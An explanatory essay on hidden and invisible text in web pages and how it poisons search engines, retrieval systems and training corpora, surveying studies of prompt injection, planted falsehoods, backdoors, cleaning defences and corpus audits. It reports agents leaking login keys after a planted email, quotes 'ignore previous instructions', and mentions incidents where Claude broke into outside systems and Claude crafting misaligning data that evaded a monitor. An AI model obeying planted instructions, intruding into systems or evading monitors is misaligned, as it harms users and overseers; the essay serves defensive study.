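In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested how search engines handle pages with hidden or altered characters. They took 100 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and put eight versions of each online, one unaltered and seven containing invisible, lookalike or control characters. They searched for the articles on Google and Bing by their normal titles. Google usually found the versions with joiners and non-joiners but not those with zero-width spaces, direction controls or lookalikes. Bing had trouble with every kind of alteration, as did Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine they tested on all of Simple English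 Wikipedia.

They also searched for the altered titles, and the engines often returned the matching altered articles. Someone could therefore publish pages about an unproven drug, spell its name with lookalike letters, and spread that spelling on social media. People who copied the name into a search box would find mostly those pages, while people who typed it would probably never see them. Hiding documents from search may be more worrying for a private document index. Boucher and colleagues point out that someone could make a patent or a court disclosure hard to find while leaving it readable.

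The effect extended to early search chatbots. When a question contained lookalikes or direction controls, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard almost always cited different sources than they did for the unaltered question. These tests are from 2023, and the companies may have fixed the problem since. A private system has the same weakness if its developers index text without first removing or converting such characters.

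Most retrieval systems now use embeddings alongside or instead of keywords. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists. One odd character in a long passage should matter less in an embedding index than in a keyword index. A hidden sentence in ordinary letters affects both, because both treat it like the rest of the passage.

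### Ranking them against the question

When it receives a question, the system scores the passages and keeps the best few. Many attacks would fail at this step. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues criticize earlier tests for assuming that the planted text had already reached the model. They added malicious instructions to 11 standard test collections and asked natural questions. Without special preparation, the system never retrieved the instructions, as one would expect, since a command to run a program doesn't resemble a question about travel expenses.

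The researchers then used an automated search to find a short string of tokens to put before the instructions. The string raised the retrieval rate to nearly 100% with eight embedding models, and the search cost as little as $0.21 per question. In one test, a single planted email made a group of agents based on GPT-4o send the user's secret login keys out more than 80% of the time. The attacker has to choose a target question in advance, but a company's employees ask many predictable questions.

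A hidden sentence on a real page may not need such a string. The splitter puts it in the same passage as the visible text around it, and the visible text can match the question. A command hidden among the bakery's paragraphs about sourdough would come up whenever someone asked about sourdough. *Illusions of Relevance* provides some support for this. Tamber and Lin inserted arbitrary sentences into relevant passages, and words from the question into irrelevant ones. Both methods could mislead retrieval models and rerankers, which are slower models that check the first results more carefully. Early search spammers used the second method when they hid keywords in their pages.

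False statements have an advantage over commands at this step because they are about the subject of the question. For example, "Mill Lane Bakery closes at noon" is very similar to "When does Mill Lane Bakery close?", and a reranker may even favour it. When Hu, Jiang and colleagues added a reranker to their test system, the success rate of their false statements fell only from 88% to 78%.

### Do models obey what they retrieve?

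The best evidence on instructions that people have put on real websites comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They chose 100 different instructions from their collection, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The researchers read every response to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of just summarizing the page.

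| Format | What the model received | Obeyed | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's words, without HTML | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's code, including tags and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Browser snapshot | A structured description of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed the instructions most often, at 8.0% on plain text. The groups of larger models followed them 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in that format.

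Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is the riskiest format because it removes the signs that text was hidden. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is inside a comment or styled to be invisible, but in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article.

The errors complicate this explanation. HTML and raw responses are long, and some pages exceeded a model's context window. A model that fails to produce a summary can't follow a hidden instruction, so these formats look safer than they are. But the errors don't explain the whole difference. Excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, and snapshots caused few errors but still had a rate of 1.1%.

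The formats also differ in whether they contain the instruction. Stripping a page to plain text removes headers and comments, so in some of those runs the model probably never received the instruction. If so, models obeyed more than 3.9% of the instructions they did receive. A snapshot may also leave out elements that the browser doesn't display, which would lower its rate without any judgement by the model. The explanation based on signs of hiding is plausible, but a cleaner test would give models the same sentence in the same format, with and without a sign that it was hidden.

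Plain text is the riskiest format for a retrieval system, but loaders usually produce it because it is short, easy to split and takes little compute to process.

### Tests with and without cleaning

Guo and Wei found much higher rates when they wrote the instructions themselves. They built a collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, about half with hidden instructions and half with visible ones, and ran it through a complete retrieval system with models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models were prompted not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text. The table shows how often they followed them anyway.

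| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | HTML sanitized | Characters normalized | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Elements placed off-screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text of images | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
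| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitizing removes or disables hidden elements and risky attributes. Normalizing applies NFKC and strips zero-width and control characters. Each method works on the kind of hiding it was designed for and has almost no effect on the other. The last column adds a rule that every sentence in the answer must cite a retrieved passage.

The defences ranked in the same order on 2,350 real pages from blogs, documentation and forums. Without any defence, models followed 22.7% of the original instructions and 28.9% of a set adapted to be more effective. With all the defences, they followed 4.3% and 5.4%. About half of the attacks that still worked were visible commands in the body of the page, which cleaning for hidden text would not remove.

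Several differences probably explain why these results are higher than the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured. Guo and Wei used older, mostly small models and gave them a few selected passages instead of a whole page. They also wrote instructions to suit the test, whereas many website owners ask for something absurd, such as millions of repetitions of the word "cabbage". The 3.9% figure is the better guide to instructions now on the web, while Guo and Wei's results are closer to what a determined attacker might achieve against an older model without defences.

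These instructions appear on 8 pages per million, so at the lower figure, a system that summarized random Common Crawl pages as plain text would obey one roughly once in three million pages. But attackers choose subjects that people ask about rather than relying on random pages.

### Have newer models outgrown hidden instructions?

Khodayari and colleagues cite a 2025 trade article whose title calls hidden prompt injection "the black hat trick AI outgrew", and their own results partly support that claim. The two closed models they tested, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-mini, followed the hidden instruction in only 5 of 800 runs. Responses from these two models also pointed out the instruction in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models.

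But the study wasn't designed to compare old models with new ones. It grouped models by size, and each group of open models mixes generations. The small models did worst as a group, and one of them belongs to the recent Qwen3.5 family. A developer who chooses a small new model to save money can't assume that it will resist.

In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German. The test used fixed instructions that weren't adapted to the model, and the only task was a single summary. One successful instruction could do more damage if the model were an agent with access to email or files, and the study didn't test whether an instruction would affect an agent's later actions.

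The claim is therefore reasonable when strong models face the crude commands common on websites. It is much less certain for instructions written by someone who can test them on the target model first. GPT-4o's failures in the email experiment show how large the difference can be, although that model is now old.

### Believing a hidden false statement

A model that never obeyed a hidden instruction could still repeat a hidden falsehood. Developers can train it to refuse commands in retrieved text, but retrieval is meant to make the model rely on statements such as "Mill Lane Bakery closes at noon", especially about things it didn't learn in training.

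Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested this on a home page they made for a fictitious academic. A retrieval system using the original page correctly answered 40 questions about the person. The researchers then added false text to the page's HTML, hidden with the same kind of styling as the bakery's December notice. The page looked the same to visitors, but the system now answered only 2 of the 40 questions correctly. The researchers presented the technique as a way for site owners to protect their content from unwanted scraping.

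This was an easy case for the attack. The person doesn't exist, so the model had no knowledge to compare with the page, and the test used a single site. A loader that removes elements with an obvious hiding style would also have dropped the false text. The result still shows what can happen when such text reaches the model and nothing contradicts it.

Stronger models didn't resist false statements much better. In the Harry Potter tests, the attack worked between 86% and 92% of the time on every model the researchers tried, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models obeyed instructions from real websites far less often, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the false statements came from a model trained to write effective ones, while most of the website instructions were crude. Paraphrasing both the question and the retrieved passages helped only a little, lowering the attack's success rate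 from 88% to 73%.

False statements can also affect opinions. Planted text increased the share of one model's answers to controversial questions that were negative in tone, from 6% to 60%.

Citations are the usual safeguard against such errors, since a user can open the source and check, but hidden text undermines this. If a chatbot tells a customer the bakery closes at noon and links to its page, the customer will find a photograph and some paragraphs about bread, but no closing time. A rule that every sentence must cite a passage, like the one Guo and Wei tested, wouldn't necessarily help, because the passage in the index does contain the claim.

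## Can hidden text be removed before training or indexing?

A customer who follows a chatbot's citation to the bakery's page can't see the hidden sentence behind the answer. People who build a corpus or an index have a better chance of catching it, because they can inspect the page's code before discarding the code. Their defences can range from opening each page in a browser to rewriting the finished text.

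### Rendering the page

A corpus builder could open every page in a browser and keep only the text that a visitor would see. This would remove even the bakery's August line, but it would not remove lookalike letters, which are visible, or expose cloaking.

Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Sprinter*, measured how much a browser slows a crawler by crawling 50,000 recorded pages from 100 sites on a 16-core server. The last column applies their speeds to 1.2 billion pages, the number that Khodayari and colleagues searched.

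| Method | Pages per second | Server-days for 1.2 billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| Static crawler | 96 | 145 |
| Sprinter, their own crawler | 31 | 448 |
| Chrome with scripts switched off | 13 | 1,068 |
| Chrome | 6 | 2,315 |

Chrome was 16 times slower than the static crawler, even though the static crawler also downloaded images, scripts and stylesheets. The gap is wider for crawlers that save only the HTML. Extracting the text after rendering takes little extra time. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) cites measurements in which a browser-based scraper spends about 13% of its time starting the browser, 85% rendering and 2% collecting data.

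These costs are high, but a company that trains large models could pay them, even with the added cost of checking each element's visibility. If such a server cost a dollar an hour, opening 1.2 billion pages in Chrome would cost about $56,000. At the same rate, opening the 252.6 billion documents in Dolma 3's web pool would cost about $11.7 million, but a developer could run the cheaper rule-based filters and deduplication first. Only 9.7 billion of Dolma 3's documents survive those steps, and opening them would cost about $450,000.

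Getting the right version of the page is harder, because an archived page may lack its stylesheet or scripts. Without `bakery.css`, a browser would display the August line in ordinary type, so the filter would keep it. Some sites load their text invisibly and use a script to fade it in, and without the script a filter would delete all of that text.

Fetching the live page avoids the problem of missing files, but the page may have changed. When Khodayari and colleagues went back after about three months, 34% of the instructions in HTML elements were gone. To find out whether the owners had deleted the text or the servers were sending different content to automated browsers, they reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser window and checked by hand, which isn't feasible for a billion pages. The safest time to render a page is during the original crawl, but developers who rely on Common Crawl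 don't control that crawl.

Sprinter uses less computation by opening only a few of a site's pages in a browser. Pages on the same site share many of their scripts, so Sprinter records which files the scripts request and fetches most of the other pages without a browser. *Toward Better Efficiency vs. Fidelity Tradeoffs in Web Archives* likewise proposes using a browser for a small, selected part of a crawl. Both methods are designed to collect complete pages, not to find hidden text, and a page fetched without a browser has no layout to inspect. But pages on one site usually share a stylesheet too, so one browser visit to the bakery's site could establish that the class "summer" is hidden. A program could then remove text with that class from the other pages.

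Rendering every page is already practical for a private search index. At six pages a second, one server could render 100,000 pages in less than five hours, and a company that indexes its own wiki has all the stylesheets needed to render the pages.

### Useful text that visitors don't see

A strict visibility rule would also delete text that people want, such as the folded answers on help pages and the ingredients and sizes that shops put behind tabs. It would remove closed menus too, but extractors try to do that anyway.

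Other text is hidden because it is for people who can't see the screen. Screen readers use it to name buttons, describe charts and read out formulas that the page displays as pictures. Written formulas are much more useful to a language model than pictures of them.

A less strict rule would keep collapsed sections and text for screen readers, but an attacker can put text in those places too. In Guo and Wei's tests, HTML sanitizing did almost nothing against instructions in screen-reader labels. The published counts cover instructions to AI systems but not collapsed answers, so we can't use them to estimate how much good text a strict rule would remove for each bad sentence.

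### Reading the style rules without a browser

An extractor can instead check the page's code for styling that hides text. This takes very little time, but it works well only when the styling is set on the element itself.

In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 1,358 of the 2,703 hidden instructions still online were in text one pixel high or less, and 281 were in elements that a style rule kept from displaying. If an extractor could read the styling, rules for those two signs would catch roughly 50% to 61% of the instructions. But the tiny text came from only 11 hosts and the undisplayed elements from 18, so the rules would work on at most 29 of the 139 hosts that had hidden instructions. The share of instructions caught is high because a few sites had many copies.

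The more widespread signs, poor contrast (54 hosts) and text outside the visible part of the window (131 hosts), are harder to use because they also occur on many ordinary pages. Detecting text underneath another element requires working out the page's layout, which is most of what a browser does.

Neural extractors, which learn to recognise a page's main text, are a slow alternative. *WCXB* (2026), a comparison of extraction programs, reports that they take 1.6 to 10.4 seconds a page on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, while most rule-based extractors take less than 100 milliseconds. Even the fastest neural extractor would take about nine times as long per page as Goel and colleagues' Chrome server.

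Retrieval systems can clean HTML with little delay. In Guo and Wei's tests, sanitizing added 31 milliseconds to a typical query of about one second. Sanitizing and character normalization together slightly lowered the quality of search results. Mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query a score of 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top, a half if it is second, and so on, fell from 0.462 to 0.450. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. These losses are modest given that the two steps cut the average rate of obeyed instructions by nearly half.

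### Cleaning up characters

Character cleaning takes less compute than other defences, but it is hard to choose what to delete. Normalization added only five milliseconds per query in Guo and Wei's tests.

Tag characters are the easy case. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), provides short programs that delete all of them. Deleting them also turns the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. AWS warns that a single pass isn't always enough in Java, which stores each tag character in two halves, because a deletion can bring two stray halves together to form a new tag character. Its Java program therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes.

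A corpus builder needs rules for zero-width characters that check the neighbouring letters, so that they keep a non-joiner in a Persian word but remove it from "sourdough". To catch lookalike letters without flagging genuine Russian, a program could flag only words that mix Cyrillic and Latin letters, but it would miss a word spelled entirely in lookalikes.

Computer code needs an exception because changing one character can break a program, but exceptions can let attacks through. Among the attacks that got past all of Guo and Wei's defences, 31% used zero-width or lookalike characters in code.

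### Using a page's source and history

Graf and colleagues propose three defences based on who wrote a piece of text and when it appeared. They did not test any of them.

Their first proposal is to separate readers' comments from the rest of the page, then delete the comments or filter them more strictly. Finding the comments shouldn't be too hard, since 85.2% of the pages in their data that had comments used WordPress. Deleting comments everywhere would be wasteful, because recipe blogs would lose readers' tips and forums would lose most of their content. The proposal would stop the kind of attacker that Graf and colleagues study but would remove few of the instructions already on the web, since few of them are in comments. Website operators could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that look for repetitive comments.

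The second proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Graf and colleagues roughly estimate that this would affect only about 0.8% of crawled pages. It would make attacks harder but not prevent them. If the effect of planted text depends on how often the model trains on it, halving the weight of these pages would force an attacker to publish about twice as many comments. It would not hinder an attacker who owns the website. Graf and colleagues also expect attacks to be easier in languages with little text online, where planted text can make up a larger share. Developers working in those languages have the most reason to check their sources, although discarding any of that text would also hurt them most.

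The third is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. The comparison could also cover any new sentence, hidden or not, but it would need copies made far apart. Comparing copies three months apart would have flagged only 6.9% of the pages with instructions, and copies a year apart 34.2%, according to Khodayari and colleagues' archive figures. This method would never flag a page that contained its hidden text from the start.

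Ordinary editing would also cause many false alarms, since news sites and shops change all the time. Deduplication can also delete the older versions needed for comparison. Dolma 3 keeps the newest of several near-copies, so its developers would have to compare them before deleting the rest.

### Rewriting the text with a model

Rewriting is the last chance to remove planted text before training. It doesn't require knowing whether text was hidden, so it works even when the HTML is gone. But Graf and colleagues' test showed that it removes random strings far more reliably than claims in ordinary prose.

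Rewriting text is also expensive. Graf and colleagues rewrote paragraphs of up to 225 words, or about 300 tokens. At that length, a corpus the size of FineWeb would need at least 60 billion model requests.

The model that rewrites a page also processes any hidden instructions in it. If it followed an instruction to output random numbers, which is a common one, those numbers could replace the article in the corpus. Graf and colleagues did not test this, and newer models would probably not follow most such instructions.

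### False alarms

Any detector will sometimes flag a clean page, and a web corpus has so many clean pages that even a tiny error rate produces many false positives. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages. The table assumes a detector that finds all 9,676, and only its false positive rate varies.

| False alarm rate | Pages wrongly flagged | Share of flagged pages with an instruction |
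|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 million | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 12,000 | 45% |

Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent pages, more than 99% of the pages it flagged would be innocent. At one minute per page, an investigator would need about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work, to read every flagged page.

A filter doesn't have this problem because nobody has to read what it removes. Deleting 1.2 million innocent pages would remove 0.1% of a corpus builder's data, and Dolma 3's rules and deduplication already discard about 96% of documents. Developers could therefore use detectors that flag too many innocent pages to be useful in an investigation. The main risk is that the mistakes won't be spread evenly. A rule against zero-width characters would most affect Persian text, and a visibility rule would most affect help pages. Removing only the suspicious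 passage instead of the whole page would reduce the damage.

In a private index of 100,000 documents, the same 0.1% rate would produce only 100 false alarms. A person could review those in an afternoon and should do so, because one of them might be the index's only page on a subject such as holiday closures.

Searching for exact phrases has a much lower false alarm rate. Khodayari and colleagues judged machine-learning detectors too slow for 1.2 billion pages, so they used an algorithm that looks for all their search phrases in a single pass. It matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 did not contain an instruction to a machine. That is about nine false alarms per million pages, few enough for people to check. However, such a search misses reworded instructions and hidden false statements. Using the phrase list as a filter would also delete many articles explaining prompt injection, which a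 model could usefully learn from.

### What developers say they do

Nearly all the steps that developers of open corpora describe are quality filters, which sort pages whose authors mostly weren't thinking about being filtered. A security filter has to keep working when someone has studied its rules and can try again after failing.

*FLUX* describes the main Common Crawl pipelines as very similar in design, with most relying on general rules about repetition, language and minimum quality. Dolma 3 and FineWeb both fit this description, though FineWeb's developers also found that selecting educational pages with a classifier improved results. Nemotron-CC relies more on classifiers. Gowtham and colleagues explain that its developers dropped the usual rule-based filters for pages the classifiers had already selected, which kept more text without lowering test scores. However, this also means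 that a well-written page with a planted sentence goes through fewer checks.

Fewer pipelines check whether statements are true. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another Common Crawl pipeline, lists factual accuracy as missing from the quality filtering in C4 and DCLM.

Developers also choose filters in a way that favours quality. *Olmo 3* describes tests in mathematics, code and general knowledge that its developers used to make decisions about data, often by training small models first. Poisoning doesn't have to lower these scores. The backdoored command-line agents that Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests, so a developer who judged filters by test scores alone would have no reason to prefer one that removed the backdoor.

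Some documented steps do target bad actors. Dolma 3 uses lists of blocked addresses. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a language model trained partly on Common Crawl, reports blocking known malicious domains and running a classifier for sensitive content. TildeOpen's filter against the Pravda network is the clearest example of a defence against deliberate influence. These steps can remove a site or subject already identified as a problem, but they would probably miss a false sentence about rye bread on an otherwise respectable page.

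None of these steps checks whether a visitor could see the text. NVIDIA's guide to processing Common Crawl with its Curator toolkit goes straight from downloading the pages to extracting their text. Graf and colleagues conclude that current filters are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections", and the published pipelines support that conclusion.

Companies that keep their training data private may do more to remove hidden text. At least one of them, Anthropic, has studied the threat closely. Its researchers helped run the experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but those experiments didn't test the company's own filters. Keeping a filter private stops attackers from testing pages against it, as they can with Dolma 3's, which anyone can download. It also prevents outsiders from finding out how well the filter works.

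## Can an audit of a finished corpus find text meant only for machines?

Anyone can audit an open corpus such as FineWeb by downloading it and looking for text that its filters missed. But extraction removed the styling that hid the bakery's December notice, so an auditor can't tell from the corpus alone that visitors never saw it.

To recover that information, the auditor has to find the text's original WARC record, which requires at least the page's address. Corpus makers don't always keep it. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large corpora, and only five came with web addresses. The Pile and OpenWebText did not, though both contain text from web pages.

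An auditor who has the record can see `display:none` on the December notice. The August line is harder to identify as hidden, because the archive may lack the stylesheet that hides it, or have a version of it from a month when the rule was different. If a developer had a model rewrite the corpus, the sentence in the corpus won't match the one on the page.

Going back to billions of pages takes a lot of resources, so auditors mostly search the plain text first and return to a page only when its text looks suspicious. The four main methods differ in how much the auditor has to know beforehand.

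| Method | What it can find | What the auditor must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a random sample | Anything common | Nothing |
| Exact search | Every copy of a string | The string |
| Full scan | Every case that fits a rule | The rule |
| Model screening | Text that a model judges harmful or out of place | What to ask the model |

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a corpus of 3 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If N is the number of documents in the corpus, k the number poisoned and n the number an auditor reads, the chance of meeting at least one is:

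```
P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n
```

For a sample of 10,000 documents, this gives 0.08%. To find the sample needed for a chosen probability, the formula can be turned round:

```
n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − k/N)
```

An auditor would have to read about 36 million documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. At one a minute, that would take 600,000 hours, or 300 years of full-time work. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a poisoned document on sight. A false claim about rye bread wouldn't stand out the way a page that breaks into random tokens would.

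A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the corpus is clean. If an auditor reads 10,000 documents and finds nothing, the true share of poisoned documents could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), which in this corpus is 900,000 documents. An audit of that size would probably miss even the instructions to AI systems that Khodayari and colleagues counted. They appeared on 8 pages per million, so a random sample of 10,000 crawled pages has only about an 8% chance of containing one.

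Sampling measures common things much better than rare ones, and hidden text in general is probably common. If a tenth of documents contained some, a sample of 10,000 would put the share at 10%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. The auditor would have to trace each document to its page and open it in a browser, but at 30 seconds a page, this would take only three and a half days with one browser. An audit of this size could fill the largest gap in the published counts, which cover search spam and AI instructions but not hidden text as a whole.

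An auditor looking for something rare needs to narrow the search first. If a test that takes little compute could cut the 3 billion documents to 30 million without losing any of the 250, reading a random 10,000 of those left would give an 8% chance of finding at least one, instead of 0.08%.

### Searching for a known string

Exact search is fast even on the largest corpora. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a public search tool for 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile, DCLM's main dataset and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. The tool uses an FM-index, a data structure that biologists use to search genomes. The index sorts every position in the text by the characters that follow it, so all the places where "sourdough" occurs are side by side. It stores this order in compressed form and can rebuild the original text from it.

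The finished index takes up 44% as much space as the text, while earlier tools needed 2 to 29 times as much space as the text. One machine with 128 virtual processors built the index in 50 days, and can count the occurrences of a phrase of up to ten characters in 0.4 seconds. A query of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus.

The tool indexes raw bytes, whereas the original infini-gram indexed tokens. Indexing bytes suits a search for invisible characters, because "sourdough" with a zero-width space in the middle is a different sequence of bytes from the ordinary word. But Xu and colleagues extracted the Common Crawl text with Resiliparse, so a search can't find anything that Resiliparse dropped, such as HTML comments.

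An exact search also misses a passage if one letter has changed. Xu and colleagues partly solved this problem when they checked whether test questions for language models had leaked into the corpora. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and counted how many appeared in the corpora. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared, and "suspicious" if at least 20% but less than 80% did. An auditor who had found one copy of a planted passage could look for edited copies in the same way, as long as some 50-character stretches remained unchanged.

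OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, starts with a passage written by one of the institute's own models and looks for word-for-word matches in that model's training data. This helps once someone has noticed a strange answer.

All of these tools require a string to search for. Zhang and colleagues could find a Nepenthes page in FineWeb because they already had archived pages from the maze to compare with it. Someone who searched for "Mill Lane Bakery" would find the false sentence about rye bread within seconds, but only the bakery's owner is likely to think to search for it.

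### Scanning everything for a pattern

A full scan reads the corpus once and records whatever fits a rule. At one gigabyte a second, scanning 46 terabytes would take about 13 hours. Rules are easy to write for tag characters outside flag emoji, zero-width spaces between Latin letters, and words that mix Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the scan will find every case.

Programs are more dependable than language models at finding hidden text. One watermark that Hellmeier tested, Innamark, replaces ordinary spaces with similar-looking space characters. Four of the six models failed to detect it, but a program that lists unusual spaces would almost certainly find it. A program that checks only for rare characters would miss another watermark, SNOW, which adds ordinary tabs and spaces to the end of a text.

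Scans can also count repeated text. Elazar and colleagues counted the most common ten-word sequences and the duplicate documents in their ten corpora, and found a lot of leftover page code and boilerplate. The most frequent duplicates included automatic notices that the crawler had been blocked. These notices were meant only for machines, because a person who opened the same address would normally have seen the page.

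Elazar and colleagues also examined document lengths. In a natural collection, the number of documents should change smoothly with length, so a spike at one exact length suggests that a program generated those documents. In C4, they followed such spikes to pages from a phone-number lookup site, fragments of JavaScript, and large sets of pages that repeated the same keywords in different orders, probably to attract search engines. C4's makers had already removed exact duplicates, but these pages remained because no two were identical.

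The audit had practical results. Dolma's makers used it while building their corpus, and it exposed bugs in their first attempt at deduplication.

An attack with 250 documents would be far less conspicuous. In C4, a question mark repeated ten times occurs 9 million times, so a phrase with 250 copies would be far down such a list. Of the 363 templates for AI instructions that Khodayari and colleagues identified, 144 appeared only once. A more sensitive scan could look for odd strings that recur on many unrelated sites, as a backdoor's trigger might, but product codes and usernames also recur this way. The scan could also miss an ordinary-looking trigger, such as the file path that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

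The auditor also has to check by hand how often a rule's matches are correct, and repeat the check for each corpus, because a rule that works on one may fail on another. Elazar and colleagues used pattern rules to find personal data, then read 100 random matches for each kind of data in each corpus. Their rule for email addresses was right 99% of the time in C4 but only 43% in the Pile. Their rule for phone numbers was right 92% of the time in C4 but only 7% in LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions.

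### How accurate is phrase matching?

The best figures on instructions to AI systems come from Khodayari and colleagues, who confirmed 12,075 of their 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, or 43%. The rest were mostly tutorials, documentation, code samples and articles about prompt injection.

An auditor of a finished corpus should expect a smaller share of matches to be genuine. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header without further review, reasonably assuming that such phrases had no other reason to appear there. At least 5,408 of the confirmed matches were in headers, which extraction removes. Without those, about 6,670 of 22,450 matches were genuine, or 30%.

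The researchers also relied on HTML to judge the remaining matches. They grouped matches by the surrounding tags, opened typical pages in a browser, and prioritized those whose styling hid the text. In a plain-text corpus, an auditor has only the wording and the surrounding text. Google's method of having Gemini judge whether a phrase fits its page would still work there. It would flag a recipe that contains "ignore previous instructions" but not a tutorial that quotes the phrase.

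These checks measure precision, the share of matches that are genuine, but they can't measure recall, the share of planted instructions that the search found. Khodayari and colleagues therefore don't know how many disguised, indirect or non-English instructions they missed. The choice of search phrases can also affect the findings. The team reports that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task, but many of the search phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", were of that type. The search would miss hidden text such as "readers often find our competitor unreliable", so the 99% figure excludes it.

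### Asking a model to judge

A language model can look for things that are hard to define with a rule, such as a paragraph that doesn't belong on its page. It is too slow to use on everything, so a faster scan usually goes first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large search of this kind through records of what the company's models did in tests and training. A first scan of 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged, about 2%.

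The search was for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again was a useful test of the method, because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of them. That search's selection had left out some transcripts that turned out to have internet access. A corpus auditor could miss documents in the same way, since the model never reviews a document that the first scan leaves out.

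A model can also be fooled. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write fine-tuning examples that would cause misalignment in a small model. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

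The researchers deliberately made this contest one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. They also used the data for fine-tuning, where it had far more influence than a few pages would have among billions. Someone planting text on the web would rarely get to practise against a company's private monitor. But an auditor of an open corpus who publishes the screening model and its instructions lets attackers practise against them. Auditors also can't simply delete fiction, because a web corpus is full of harmless stories about people behaving badly.

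Training data can be harmful even if no single document in it looks harmful. Balcells Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work in which individually innocuous facts about a person's life made a model broadly misaligned. The number lists that taught a model to speak German are another example. A screener that reads one document at a time cannot spot a pattern that exists only across many documents.

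### Testing the trained model

If the text looks innocent, an auditor could test the model instead. This works best for planted behaviour that needs no trigger. For example, a developer can ask a model about Boeing and Airbus and compare its answers with those of a model trained on other data, but someone has to think to ask about aircraft makers.

Ordinary tests reveal little when the poisoning depends on a trigger. The models that Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned to produce gibberish behaved normally until they received the trigger. Kumar and colleagues suggest looking inside the model instead, for example by measuring how much its predictions change from one layer to the next. But each of their measurements compares a prompt containing the trigger with the same prompt without it, so an auditor would already have to know the trigger.

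*Follow the Gradient* (2026) studies a method that starts from a harmful answer. Its test case is a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The method compares the directions in which a training example and the harmful answer would each shift the model's parameters. If the directions are similar, the example may have contributed to the answer. This could help investigate an incident, but a dormant backdoor produces no harmful answer to start from.

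Model tests are more useful when a scan of the corpus supplies candidate triggers. An auditor could collect odd strings that recur on unrelated sites and put each into a set of prompts. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the rare-string trigger worked on 10.5% of test prompts, with 32 attempts at each. At that rate, an auditor would need about 20 prompts, or 640 responses, for a nearly 90% chance of exposing one trigger. Testing 10,000 candidates would take 6.4 million responses, which a large developer could generate. The prompts would also have to allow the behavior that the backdoor produces. Trivia questions, for example, would not reveal a backdoor that runs commands.

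### Corpora that outsiders can't open

Outsiders cannot run any of the corpus searches when a company keeps its training data private. Elazar and colleagues noted in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had said little about the sources, size or contents of their data.

Outsiders can search Common Crawl, which many companies have used. Xu and colleagues estimated that indexing the entire archive, about a petabyte of text, would take one machine 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines 19 hours. A match would show that a crawler could have collected a passage, but not that the passage got through a company's private filters. Finding no match wouldn't rule out that the passage was on a page only the company's own crawler had visited.

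Website owners can learn a little more by marking their own text, as in the experiments with copyright traps and random strings. These tests need the model's probability for each token, which many commercial services don't provide, and they detect only text that the owner marked in advance. Occasionally a peculiar error reveals part of a model's training data, as "vegetative electron microscopy" did for GPT-3.

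Companies could allow more auditing without publishing their data. A search service that returned only the number of matches would let researchers check a suspected phrase, and limits on its use could stop anyone from reconstructing the text piece by piece. Independent auditors could also work inside the company. In a July 2026 article cited by *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research called for third-party assessments of training runs.

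### A practical audit

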